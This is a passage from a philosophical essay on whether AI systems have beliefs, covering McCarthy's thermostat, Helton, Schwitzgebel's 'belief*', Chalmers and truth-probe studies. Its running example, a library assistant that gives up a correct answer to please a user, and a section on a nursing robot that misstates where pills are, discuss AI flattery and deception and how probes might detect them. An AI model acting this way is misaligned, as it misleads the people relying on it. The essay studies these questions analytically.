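| It wanted to please and lied | Closes at six | Closes at six | It needs an extra goal, which involves lying |
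| It had beliefs only about what users like | None about closing time | None about closing time | It doesn't easily explain the reminder set for five |

Suppose the first two assignments are good and the third isn't. The two good ones agree about the period before the objection, so the assistant believed then that the library closes at six, as Ines says. They disagree about the period after it, so by the end the assistant believed neither that the library closes at six nor that it closes at eight. If the third assignment is also good, the assistant never believed anything about closing time.

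McCarthy didn't expect equally good assignments of beliefs to differ this much. If they did, he thought, we would notice ambiguities in our friends' beliefs that we couldn't resolve. But one conversation with an AI assistant is more like a very short coded message, which can be decoded in several equally good ways.

For McCarthy, the third assignment is good if its beliefs "agree with our ideas of what beliefs M would have". He also says that his criteria would be bad if they allowed assignments that differed widely from our intuitions. So he still uses the ordinary notion of belief as the standard, and of Carnap's four requirements, he takes similarity especially seriously.

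Judging belief assignments by their agreement with "our ideas" causes a problem in the case of the thermostat. Most of us can say what a thermostat would believe if it believed anything, and McCarthy's three beliefs are the natural choice. But many people also think that it believes nothing at all. If that view counts among "our ideas", the best assignment gives the thermostat no beliefs. McCarthy therefore has to follow the ordinary notion about what a machine believes but depart from it about which machines have beliefs. That departure widens the concept, and agreement with our ideas can't justify it.

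His definition of a legitimate ascription doesn't justify it either. If we hear that a woman believes the room is too cold, we learn that she may say so, close a window, fetch a jumper or ask someone else to turn up the heating. If we hear the same about a thermostat, we learn that it is signalling for heat, which is hardly the same information. The definition fits the library assistant better, because "it believes the library closes at six" tells us about both its answers and its plans, as it would with a friend.

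### If thermostats have beliefs, does everything?

In *Can Computers Think*, the philosopher John Searle calls McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs his favourite among the exaggerated claims made for computers. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's story of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that the temperature was just right.

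Searle had a serious objection. In his view, the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and a theory that denies this is false. The charge that McCarthy makes belief trivial runs roughly as follows:

1. A theory of belief should tell us what distinguishes things with minds from everything else.
2. If a thermostat has beliefs, so does almost any machine.
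3. So a theory that gives thermostats beliefs can't tell us what distinguishes things with minds.

Berk makes a similar objection to Putnam in *Putnam's Problem of the Robot and Extended Minds*. Berk argues that if we may choose to call a sophisticated robot conscious, nothing stops us from calling a pulley or a fork conscious too, and the word would then mean nothing. But Putnam would extend the concept only to robots that share our psychology, which excludes pulleys and forks. The objection is stronger against McCarthy, who sets no such condition.

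McCarthy rejected the second premise. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he denied that telephones, light switches and calculators all have beliefs. He argued that we should ascribe beliefs only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about a system. For example, we might tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He had already said that it is hard to ascribe beliefs to a car, although a car is much more complex than a thermostat.

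Even if every machine had beliefs, the concept could still explain a good deal. Every physical object has a temperature, and we explain many things by citing an object's temperature. Similarly, if both thermostats in McCarthy's house have beliefs, it can still matter which of them believes something false. McCarthy says that an ascription has to distinguish a machine's present state from other states it could be in, or from the states of other machines.

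This reply keeps the concept from being empty, but it doesn't explain how people differ from thermostats, which is what Searle wanted to know. Because "belief" applies to both on this reply, we would have to point to other differences, such as people's ability to reason from one belief to another. Searle's starting point counts against McCarthy only if McCarthy is using "belief" in the ordinary sense. If McCarthy has widened that sense, the two may not disagree about thermostats.

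McCarthy also compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to describe empty sets and sets with one member, but the system works better if it includes 0 and 1. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), he conceded that nobody would need the concept of belief if it applied only to thermostats.

The comparison is good, but mathematicians don't always include the simplest case. They no longer count 1 as a prime, because excluding it means that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order. If 1 were prime, 6 would be 2 × 3 but also 1 × 2 × 3. Whether to include thermostats should likewise depend on the generalisations we want to make about believers. McCarthy's thermostat fits the generalisation that believers do what they think will achieve their goals, but it has only one goal, so it doesn't fit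 the generalisation that believers can use the same belief in pursuing many different goals.

### Naming a program after what it should do

Another danger is that the people who build a machine may be the ones who describe it. In 1976, three years before McCarthy's paper, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. He called the mistake "wishful mnemonics", which Ireson-Paine explains as programmers naming parts of a program after what they would like it to do rather than what it does.

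*Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott's main example, a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott argues that this researcher has assumed what he needs to prove, and is the person most likely to be misled. He thinks the researcher should call the loop "G0034" and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 does part of what understanding involves.

McCarthy's criteria can serve as a test of this kind, because they concern what a machine does and how its states change, regardless of what its programmer called those states. But one of his reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program is that the beliefs are likely to match the structure its designer had in mind, which is the assumption McDermott warns against. McCarthy did see the general danger, and wrote in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* that people easily fool themselves when they want to believe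 something.

Training produces a language model's inner states, so its developers don't write a part called "BELIEF". But a researcher who later finds a pattern of activity needs a name for it, and may be tempted to call it a belief. If the researcher finds a state in the library assistant that goes with the answer "six", McDermott's advice is to call it G0034 before calling it a belief about closing time. The researcher then has to show that G0034 also affects the schedule, and that it changes when the assistant reads the library's new opening hours.

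### Where to draw the line

McCarthy's comparison with the car shows that we can't use complexity to decide where belief begins. Usefulness looks like a more promising criterion. An engineer saves no effort by ascribing beliefs to a thermostat, but without ascribing beliefs to people, we have no practical way to predict what they will do.

McCarthy argues that the concept of belief would be useful even to beings with complete knowledge of their world's physics. His example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The grid can contain patterns that work as computers and copy themselves. He imagines such patterns as robots that know the rules of their world and exactly how it began. They could simulate its history, but the simulation would run more slowly than the world itself and never catch up with the present. So he claims they would need to ascribe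 beliefs and purposes to one another in order to interact.

This suggests that a thing has beliefs if ascribing them predicts what it does and no simpler description predicts it as well. A hurricane fails this test, even though it is too complex to simulate in full, because ascribing beliefs to it wouldn't help predict what it does. A thermostat fails because a simpler description is enough. People pass the test, and the library assistant also passes for now.

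However, a threshold based on usefulness depends on who is doing the predicting. A child may need to hear that the thermostat thinks the room is hot, while a heating engineer doesn't. It would be odd to say that the thermostat has beliefs for the child but not for the engineer. By this standard, the library assistant would also lose its beliefs if someone built a tool that predicted its output more easily in other terms, even though the assistant hadn't changed. And we would still have beliefs even if a cleverer species could predict us without mentioning them. Usefulness is a good reason to ascribe a belief, but it can't be what having the belief consists in.

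A better threshold would depend on what the system itself can do. We could require that it can use one belief in pursuing different goals, combine beliefs to reach a conclusion none of them would support alone, and correct a belief using more than one kind of evidence. These conditions aren't arbitrary, because such abilities are what make it worth talking about separate beliefs at all. When a state can lead to only one action, as in the thermostat, saying "it believes the room is too cold" adds nothing to saying "it is signalling for heat".

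A system can meet each of the conditions to a greater or lesser degree, so someone has to choose how much is enough. The resulting boundary can be vague without being arbitrary, because some cases are still clear. The thermostat falls clearly below the threshold, and most people fall clearly above it. The library assistant used the closing time to order the errands and set a reminder, which is more than any thermostat can do. It did much worse at correcting the belief, because it gave up "six" without any evidence. Ines could widen the concept to include the assistant and still exclude the thermostat, but she would have to explain why the assistant's poor handling of evidence shouldn't exclude it too.

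## Restricting the word or adding a second term

The library assistant gave up "six" without any evidence. One way to deny that such a system has beliefs is to require that believers handle evidence properly. Grace Helton sets a condition of this kind when she requires that believers be able to revise their beliefs, though she has in mind people with the opposite problem, whose views no evidence can change.

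### Views that nothing can change

In *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, Helton imagines a woman, Sheryl, who has excellent evidence that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one view, while the rest of her mind works as before. The market moves to Sundays. Sheryl sees the flyers, hears the news from her friends and even wanders into the Sunday market. She still tells everyone that it is on Fridays and turns up every Friday to shop. Helton concludes that Sheryl does not believe that the market is on Fridays.

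Her argument has two premises:

1. Anyone who believes something, and has strong enough evidence against it that nothing else defeats, rationally ought to revise the belief.
2. Anyone who rationally ought to revise a mental state is able to, with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have.
3. So anyone who believes something and has such evidence against it is able to revise the belief.

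Revising a belief can mean dropping it, suspending it or holding it less firmly. People can do this without deciding to, just as they can fall asleep or recognise a voice.

Helton supports the second premise by pointing out that someone who can't read Mandarin isn't irrational for keeping a view that a Mandarin text contradicts. The philosopher Sharon Ryan has a counterexample to the general idea that "ought" implies "can" in matters of belief. Suppose you love a friend so much that no evidence could convince you she stole from you. It seems you ought to change your mind even though you can't. Helton replies that affection is a mental state, not a mechanism or a skill. Without the affection, you could follow the evidence, so your view still counts as a belief, whereas Sheryl has lost the mechanism itself.

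The condition requires only that people be able to revise their beliefs, so stubborn and biased people still have beliefs. Helton thinks any theory on which humans have few or no beliefs must be wrong, and she cites experiments in which people moderated their views when encouraged to consider contrary evidence. She calls the result "moderately revisionary", because most of the states we took to be beliefs still qualify. The doubtful cases include clinical delusions, religious convictions and prejudices that people disavow. Juliet's low opinion of her athletic students, for example, would be a belief only if she could give it up.

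Under the restriction, Sheryl doesn't believe that the market is on Fridays, even though she sincerely says that it is, plans around it and draws conclusions from it. Most people would surely say that she thinks so. Helton admits that this verdict is counterintuitive at first, but replies that a person might do all these things with a long-running fantasy, which wouldn't make the fantasy a belief. Helton suggests that Sheryl's state is a supposition, a thought she merely entertains, or a pretence. But Sheryl isn't pretending, and she carries bags to the market every week, which people don't do when they merely suppose that a market is on Fridays.

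### Can an AI system revise its views?

Helton discusses only people, and how her condition applies to an AI system depends on what the believer is. Suppose a model's training data gave a library's closing time as six, and a user planning a visit pastes in a new notice giving eight. The assistant accepts the notice and reschedules the visit, but in a new chat the next day it gives six again. If the believer exists only within one conversation, it revised its view, but if the believer is the model, it couldn't revise its view, because its weights stay fixed until developers retrain it, and retraining is more like learning Mandarin than like reading it. An assistant that saves the correction in a note and consults it the next day can also revise its view across conversations.

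Giving way to a frown doesn't show the ability to respond to evidence, which is what Helton requires. Someone who agreed with every objection would give up true and false views alike, and we wouldn't say that evidence had changed their mind. We could test the assistant by comparing its reaction to a frown with its reaction to the library's own notice. If the notice has much more effect, the assistant can respond to evidence, although it is also too eager to please. It would then meet Helton's condition, which rules out only views that evidence can't change. To exclude the assistant, Viktor would have to add that a belief must withstand pressure that carries no evidence. Many people would fail that condition on some subjects, because they also give way when someone frowns.

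The first premise may exclude machines more directly. It implies that something without rational obligations can't have a belief that goes against its evidence. Helton holds that people can be blameworthy for an irrational belief because it shows how little they care about truth. Someone who thinks no AI systems care about truth could use this part of her view to deny that they have beliefs, however readily they change their answers. Hofweber and colleagues would disagree about models trained to be truthful, since they think norms of coherence apply to those models.

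Posłajko suggests a different restriction. He imagines a robot that is "basically a mix of a chatbot and a Roomba" (a robot vacuum cleaner). It answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers, and uses its "beliefs" to achieve the aims it was given, but it has no plans or motivations of its own. He tentatively denies that it is a true believer, because it lacks most of the other dispositions that normally accompany belief. On his view beliefs have no hidden essence, so he has to base the distinction on the robot's dispositions rather than its inner machinery.

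That condition would exclude the library assistant if it only pursues its users' goals. The condition makes sense if we want to reserve "believer" for agents with lives of their own, but Ines can still ask why that matters to whether the assistant has a belief about when the library closes.

### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel proposes a second term instead of arguing over whether such systems qualify as believers. A system believes* something if it has the right behavioural dispositions, along with cognitive dispositions that we can describe in terms of behaviour. Schwitzgebel gives five conditions for language models, and we can apply them to the assistant's first answer.

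| Condition for believing* that the library closes at six | The library assistant |
|---|---|
| It consistently says so when someone asks | It said "six" in this conversation, and we would have to ask again in new chats |
| It often says so, or something that fits, when the closing time matters to what it is writing | It put the library first in the plan |
| It rarely denies it, claims not to know, or denies what plainly follows from it | It said "eight" as soon as the user objected |
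| It usually draws the conclusions that follow from it and its other beliefs*, where they matter | It set a reminder to leave at five |
| All this is fairly stable unless new evidence turns up | It switched without any |

The assistant does well on planning and badly on stability. Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves the conditions vague, as they are for personality traits, and thinks an ascription need only be good enough for the purpose at hand. So "it believes* that the library closes at six" may be good enough for an engineer who wants to know why the reminder is set for five, but not for someone who wants to know whether the assistant will stand by its answer.

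In 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that the language models of the time did not generally meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. In March of that year, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In a single reply, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He made an exception for common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, on which the models were very stable. Developers have long since replaced both models, so his examples don't show how many beliefs* the leading systems have now. The conditions still apply, but to one statement at a time, so a model can believe* that Paris is the capital of France without believing* anything about the neighbours of manganese.

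Schwitzgebel's best example is a robot that helps nurses. Yesterday it left a patient's pills in a drawer, and someone has since moved them. When the pills are due, the robot rolls to that drawer, finds it empty, and says, "The pills are supposed to be here; did somebody move them?" It then starts a search or calls for help rather than holding out an empty hand to the patient. We would naturally say that the robot thought the pills were in the drawer.

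This case is stronger than the library case because the robot's words and movements agree and it responds appropriately when things turn out differently. The location of the pills also doesn't explain where the robot went. A simpler machine might go to the same drawer because someone had programmed the route, but it would probably continue its round and offer the patient nothing. None of this depends on whether the robot is conscious, which is why Schwitzgebel adds the asterisk.

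### Quasi-beliefs and generalised attitudes

Chalmers's "quasi-belief" requires even less. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted, by some suitable scheme, as that of something with the belief. Interpretationists offer the same condition as a theory of belief. Chalmers only uses it to define a new word, so he can say that a language model has quasi-beliefs without taking a position on whether they are also beliefs. People have quasi-beliefs too, so the prefix is a little misleading, because it suggests that a quasi-belief is not a real belief.

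Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's own warning that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". A Roomba with a map of an apartment has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the rooms. Congdon objects that ELIZA could also have quasi-desires, although talking to ELIZA is nothing like talking to a modern chatbot. Congdon also argues that we eventually have to settle whether a language model has quasi-beliefs or actual beliefs.

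That complaint is fair if someone offers quasi-belief as an answer to Viktor. But an engineer who wants to know which closing time the assistant used when it set the reminder can use the word without settling Viktor's question first.

Congdon's other objection is that a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, for example by telling it to play a villain. He thinks this means we are describing a prediction that depends heavily on context, not a psychological state, and he prefers to say that models "predict" and "steer". However, an interpreter who can see the prompt may decide that the system is only playing a part, as an actor does, and that its quasi-beliefs haven't changed. There is more reason to say they have changed if the system's plans change along with what it says. Using "predict" also brings back an old ambiguity, because the assistant might be predicting the next word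 or predicting that the library door will be locked after six.

In other work, Chalmers starts from what goes on inside a system. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wants researchers to build "thought loggers", which would record an AI system's most relevant propositional attitudes over time. These are attitudes, such as belief and desire, to something that can be true or false. A list of the topics active in the network would not be enough, because if a system represents a war, it matters a great deal whether it takes the war to have begun or has the goal of starting one.

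To avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds, he proposes logging "generalised" propositional attitudes, which don't have to be mental states or have sentence-like contents. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings therefore counts, and so do the states of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Finding out whether a system has genuine beliefs is a separate project, which he calls mentalistic interpretability.

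A log of the library conversation could rule out a change of mind if it showed that the assistant still represented the closing time as six while it was writing "eight", and that it had the user's approval as a goal. But someone would first have to work out what makes a state the assistant's view of the closing time rather than, say, its guess about what the user thinks. Chalmers accepts that defining the attitudes will take work, but he expects them to obey at least the familiar principle that a system which wants something will do what it believes will bring it about.

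### Two kinds of belief in everyone

In *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, Curry (2023) also uses two terms, distinguishing attitudes of belief, which people attribute to one another in everyday life, from cognitive states of belief, which some cognitive scientists posit as working parts of the mind. This distinction does not divide people from machines. Animals can have attitudes of belief, and one example in Curry's dissertation, *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, is a cat called Anouk who believes it is dinner time.

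Curry thinks that attitudes of belief depend on the models people use to make sense of one another, and compares believing with being nutritious. A peach contains the same chemicals whether or not anyone can digest them, but we call them nutrients only because of what they do for those who eat peaches. Similarly, a mixed set of dispositions counts as one belief only in relation to the models people use to understand one another. This holds whatever scientists discover about cognitive states of belief, even if there are none.

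On this division, finding a state in the assistant's network that stores "six" and helps produce the schedule might show that the assistant has a cognitive state of belief. But Ines's claim was about the everyday attitude, so she would still have to show that the assistant's conduct as a whole fits our model of someone who thinks the library closes at six. Likewise, a psychologist might find that Juliet has stored the information that athletes are as capable as her other students, while everyone who watches her teach denies that she believes it. Curry's terms are therefore better than "belief*" for separating laboratory findings from everyday claims, but they don't record any doubt about whether a machine is conscious.

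### Would the second word last?

Schwitzgebel's argument about "schmelief" counts against adding any second term. Jordan differs from Trina only in his inner structure, so if we said that he "schmelieves" what she believes, we would soon want a third word that covers them both. Schwitzgebel suggests "lululieve" and expects it to become the word we normally use.

"Belief*" applies to any system with the right behavioural and cognitive dispositions. Most human believers have those dispositions, so the nurse and the robot can both believe* that the pills are in the drawer, and no third word is needed to cover them both. If the argument carries over, people will use "belief*" for both and will hardly ever need the narrower word "belief".

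Schwitzgebel expects people to say that the robot "thinks" or "knows" where the pills are, because that is easier than pronouncing an asterisk. He expects this use to become part of the words' literal meaning in time, and the question of whether robots "really believe" to seem like "a philosopher's quibble". He adds that people will still care which systems are conscious, and will need other words to talk about it.

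As an argument about what people should do, though, the schmelief case applies only partly to the robot. Jordan feels what Trina feels, but the robot may feel nothing, and on Schwitzgebel's own account, experience is part of what we care about in belief. We can ignore the difference between the nurse and the robot when we ask where the pills are, but not when we ask what someone privately thinks of our new boyfriend. So the argument supports a shared word for the first kind of conversation and gives no reason to drop the narrower word in the second.

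The argument can also be used against Helton. Both before and after her lesion, Sheryl has a state that leads her to go to the market on Fridays, and anyone hoping to meet her there would want one word for the state before and the state after. A friend trying to tell her that the market has moved would care about the difference, because arguing with her is pointless after the lesion. Helton's restriction marks that useful difference, but saying "she believes it and nothing will change her mind" conveys it while still calling the state a belief.

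Dropping the asterisk could be harmless. "Computer" was once a job title, and people could still say who was human after they began using the word for machines. If a nurse tells a colleague that the robot thinks the pills are in the second drawer, the colleague learns all she wanted to know, which is where the robot will go.

The greater danger is that speakers drop Schwitzgebel's conditions along with the asterisk. If a robot has a stable belief* that a patient has taken his pills, and would revise it if it found them in the drawer, its report is some evidence that he has taken them, whether or not the robot is conscious. If people say "the robot thinks he's taken them" of any robot that produces the sentence, a colleague who hears this can't tell from the word "thinks" whether she should check. A disclaimer about consciousness would not help her decide, because she needs to know whether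 the robot's belief* is stable and responds properly to evidence.

### Did it lie?

The missing asterisk can also make a bad argument look good. Suppose the nursing robot rolls to the second drawer for the pills while telling the patient that they are in the first. Someone might argue:

1. The robot believes* that the pills are not in the first drawer.
2. It asserted that they are.
3. Whoever asserts something they believe to be false lies.
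4. So the robot lied.
5. So the robot is to blame.

The inference to "the robot lied" fails because the principle about lying concerns belief, and we know only that the robot has a belief*. The mistake, which philosophers call equivocation, is easy to miss when people say the argument aloud without the asterisk, because both premises then seem to be about the same thing.

There are two ways to repair the argument. One is to show that the robot has a belief in the ordinary sense, which brings back the dispute that the asterisk was meant to avoid. The other is to change the principle so that anyone who asserts something they believe* to be false is lying. We could adopt that as a definition, but it would be safer to call it lying*. Whichever word we use, the robot wouldn't automatically deserve blame. We blame liars partly because they understood what they were doing and could have told the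 truth, and the definition of belief* guarantees neither. Even people don't always deserve blame for lying, as when someone lies to protect a friend from an attacker.

It is also doubtful that the robot asserted anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's outputs have literal meaning only if they are backed by intentions that such models can't plausibly have. If so, the robot asserted nothing with its sentence about the first drawer, however the patient took it. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe. Actors don't lie when they speak false lines. But a patient who needs the pills isn't playing make-believe, and learning that the robot had only said* where they were would be little comfort.

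Some recent definitions of AI deception avoid the equivocation by leaving out the speaker's beliefs. On these definitions, a system is deceptive if it regularly causes people to have false beliefs because this serves some goal other than telling the truth. The only beliefs involved are those of the people it misleads, and nobody disputes that people have beliefs. A misprinted timetable doesn't count, since it has no goals. An assistant that learned in training to win approval by agreeing with users might count, even if it had no belief about when the library closes.

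This definition needs an account of the system's goals instead of its beliefs, and goals may be no easier to establish. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes a comparison with animals, listing feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating as reasonable guesses about what an animal wants, whereas researchers still dispute what drives, if any, a language model has.

Honesty is harder to define without referring to the speaker's beliefs, because an honest speaker says what it takes to be true. Keeling and Street discuss researchers who, for instance, want systems to report their own confidence accurately. Belief* can replace belief in the definition of honesty. A developer could call a system dishonest* when it says something that conflicts with what it believes*, and compare how often two systems do this, without deciding whether either has a mind.

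Even this is difficult with a system that only produces text. One of Schwitzgebel's conditions is that a system rarely denies what it believes*, so every false statement a chatbot makes about the library is also some evidence that it never had the belief*. We can excuse an occasional denial if something explains it, as we do when Trina spares a friend's feelings, but a chatbot that lied* consistently would look just like one with a different belief*. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that it is easy to catch a model contradicting itself, but if the model takes no actions, it isn't obvious which statement to treat as its true belief. This is a reason to study agents that act as well as talk.

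The nursing robot does act, and its going to the second drawer was good evidence that it believed* the pills were there. The hospital can take the robot off the ward and ask its makers why it told the patient something else, without first deciding whether to call that a lie.

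## Working definitions of belief in AI research and what the tests show

Researchers who run experiments on AI systems need a term for what they measure, and many choose "belief" and define it by their test. As early as 2021, Peter Hase and colleagues treated a language model's answers to factual questions as its beliefs. They checked whether the answers stayed consistent when the questions were reworded and when the model was asked about their implications. They concluded that the models of the time had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

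Some researchers state explicitly what they mean by "belief". In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) say that a model believes a fact to mean that it "behaves as if it does". Such definitions are explications in Carnap's sense. They differ a good deal in which parts of the ordinary notion they give up, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same system.

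### Four conditions on an inner state

Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what a state inside a language model would have to do to count as belief-like. They look inside because researchers can read and change every number in the network, and because the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on a language model. An economist can offer someone a choice between a dollar if one thing happens and a dollar if another does, and infer which she thinks is more likely. He can also pay a forecaster by her Brier score, so that she expects to earn most by stating her real confidence. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it.

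They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state marks true statements as true and false ones as false, on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: the markings fit together. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false. It also treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike.
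- Uniformity: the network marks truth in the same way whether a statement is about cities, numbers or people.
- Use: the model relies on the marking when it produces text.

To test for use, a researcher can change the marking and see whether the model's behavior changes. Suppose a model is asked whether someone going out in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. The researcher then edits the activations so that the network marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the marking probably guided its advice. Real cases are harder because what a model does with a belief also depends on other influences on its behavior. For example, a liar relies on true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does, but uses them to mislead.

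Herrmann and Levinstein use accuracy as a condition for belief in a model, though they accept that reasonableness may be the more appealing standard philosophically. Asking only for reasonable beliefs would be closer to the ordinary notion, since people can believe something false on good evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy because it is easier to test. Nobody can say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. They also want beliefs to explain why language models do so well, and true beliefs explain success better than reasonable ones.

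The condition covers only settled matters, so a model would not fail it because of one outdated closing time in its training data. But a model trained on systematically false text would fail, even if it reasoned and planned as well as a person who had been deceived. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that reasonableness might be the better standard for such a model. They also hope that a method that works on settled facts will later help find false beliefs.

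Their definition keeps much of the ordinary notion, including truth, inference, the guidance of action and the assumption that a belief is an inner cause, but it drops conviction and experience. It also leaves open how a model's beliefs at one time should relate to its beliefs at another, so a state could meet all four conditions and still disappear as soon as a user disapproved.

The uniformity condition adds to the ordinary notion of belief. We say that Sydney has beliefs about beer and geography without checking whether her brain marks truths about both in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein call the condition pragmatic, because researchers would struggle to read a model that marked truths differently in different domains. Uniformity is a sensible requirement for a measurement. But better instruments might reveal a common scheme where researchers now find none, and it would be odd if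 whether a model had beliefs depended on the researcher's equipment.

If a marking met all four conditions, researchers could use it to check whether a model was answering a question honestly, even when they didn't know the answer themselves.

### A probe that missed the word "not"

To build a truth probe, researchers feed a model statements that they know to be true or false and record its activations at the last word. By the time the model processes "round" in "The earth is round", it has drawn on the earlier words, so any judgement about the whole statement could show up in those activations. The probe receives only the activations, not the sentence, and learns to turn them into a number between 0 and 1.

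In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training and got impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann then rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. They noticed that the statements contained almost no negations, so they added some. About half of the negated statements were true, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

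| Test statements | Negated statements in the probe's training | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, such as "The earth orbits the sun" | None | 81–83% |
| Negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" | None | 37–41% |
| Negated facts | 550 about companies | 53–60% |

In the last row, the probes had even trained on the positive versions of the statements in the test.

A probe that ignored "not" would have classified only about 18% of the negated statements correctly, because it would have been wrong wherever it was right on the versions without "not". These probes did better than that but worse than guessing. They had apparently learned to detect something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences, perhaps how naturally the words go together. The model may still have represented truth well in a way the probes missed.

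More varied training examples would help probes handle sentences containing "not", but Herrmann and Levinstein point to a problem that is harder to fix. Researchers can train probes only on statements whose truth is settled, and the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe might detect one of those properties instead of truth, and its mistakes would then appear only on disputed questions, where people most want to use it.

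Coherence alone doesn't solve this. Another method, from Collin Burns and colleagues, looks for a pattern that treats each statement and its negation as opposites, without using information about which is true. Researchers can therefore apply it even to questions they can't answer, such as whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. But the claims most Westerners believe are also fairly coherent, as are the claims that would be true in some imaginary world, so the method could pick out either of these instead. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile too.

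### What later probes found

Later probes have done better. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes one that distinguishes true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B. The information appears in the early and middle stages of processing and is later lost or becomes harder to read. So a model that gives a wrong answer may still have encoded which answer was right. If that happened in the library case, the assistant's "eight" would be poor evidence that it had lost track of "six".

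Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. They used linear probes, which compute weighted sums of activations. They placed some probes on the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and others on individual attention heads.

Mendozza and Søgaard found that large models were strongly sensitive to truth. Pushing the activations along the direction that a probe had found reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence that the models use that direction. Probes trained on varied data found a direction for truth that held across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as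 a minimal form of functionalism.

This is the most direct evidence so far that something in a language model meets the conditions. The moderate coherence score matters, though, because earlier probes failed on coherence. A marking that guides behaviour but sometimes labels both a statement and its negation as true would fall short of what people expect of a belief, although people's own beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

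A probe's success also depends on its design. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses "belief" to mean the answer a model is going to give. It reports that, on multiple-choice questions, a linear probe correctly predicted the final answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 32% of the time, while an attention probe, a more flexible kind, did so 88% of the time. Guessing among four options would be right about 25% of the time. Someone using only the linear probe would have concluded that the model's activations held almost no information about its final answer.

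A powerful probe might work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. To check for this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on random labels. It did no better than chance, so the information was probably already in the network. But a model doesn't always give the answer it takes to be true. If the library assistant was about to say "eight" to please the user, a perfect probe of this kind would have read "eight".

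*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to models playing a role, using false statements that people of a certain era believed. The researchers found one signal for truth and a nearly independent one for what the era endorsed. A network can therefore carry both signals at once, so anyone trying to read the model's belief has to decide whether to look for what is true or for what the character would accept. The researchers also warn that their truth probe may track how likely or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

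### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder do not examine the network's internals. In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder describes the wider project as a search for the right high-level descriptions of how language models make decisions. Smolin and Wilder's test is close to Goldstein and Lederman's condition that beliefs should predict actions well enough, but it also measures how well they predict them.

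The researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile, for example a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, and the unknown is whether a certain player is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average result.

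For each case, the models answered sixteen separate prompts. Three asked how likely the unknown was: one for a number and two for a choice among five categories. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision on stated terms, with four versions of each of these:

- A threshold, such as "screen if the probability is at least 20%".
- A bet with given winnings and losses.
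- A statement of how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

The terms match across the three framings. Suppose a bet wins r points if the patient is ill and loses one point if he isn't, and the probability that he is ill is z. The expected gain is rz − (1 − z), which is positive when

z > 1 / (r + 1)

The same choice is correct under a threshold of 1/3, a bet that wins two points, and a rule on which missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one.

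If a model acts as if it had a degree of belief z, that one number should predict all sixteen answers. Smolin and Wilder never observe z and have to estimate it from the answers. They link it to decisions with the formula

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here a = 1 means that the model acts, for example by recommending screening, and τ is the threshold that the prompt implies. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). A positive α means a general tendency to act, and β sets how strongly the choice depends on the belief.

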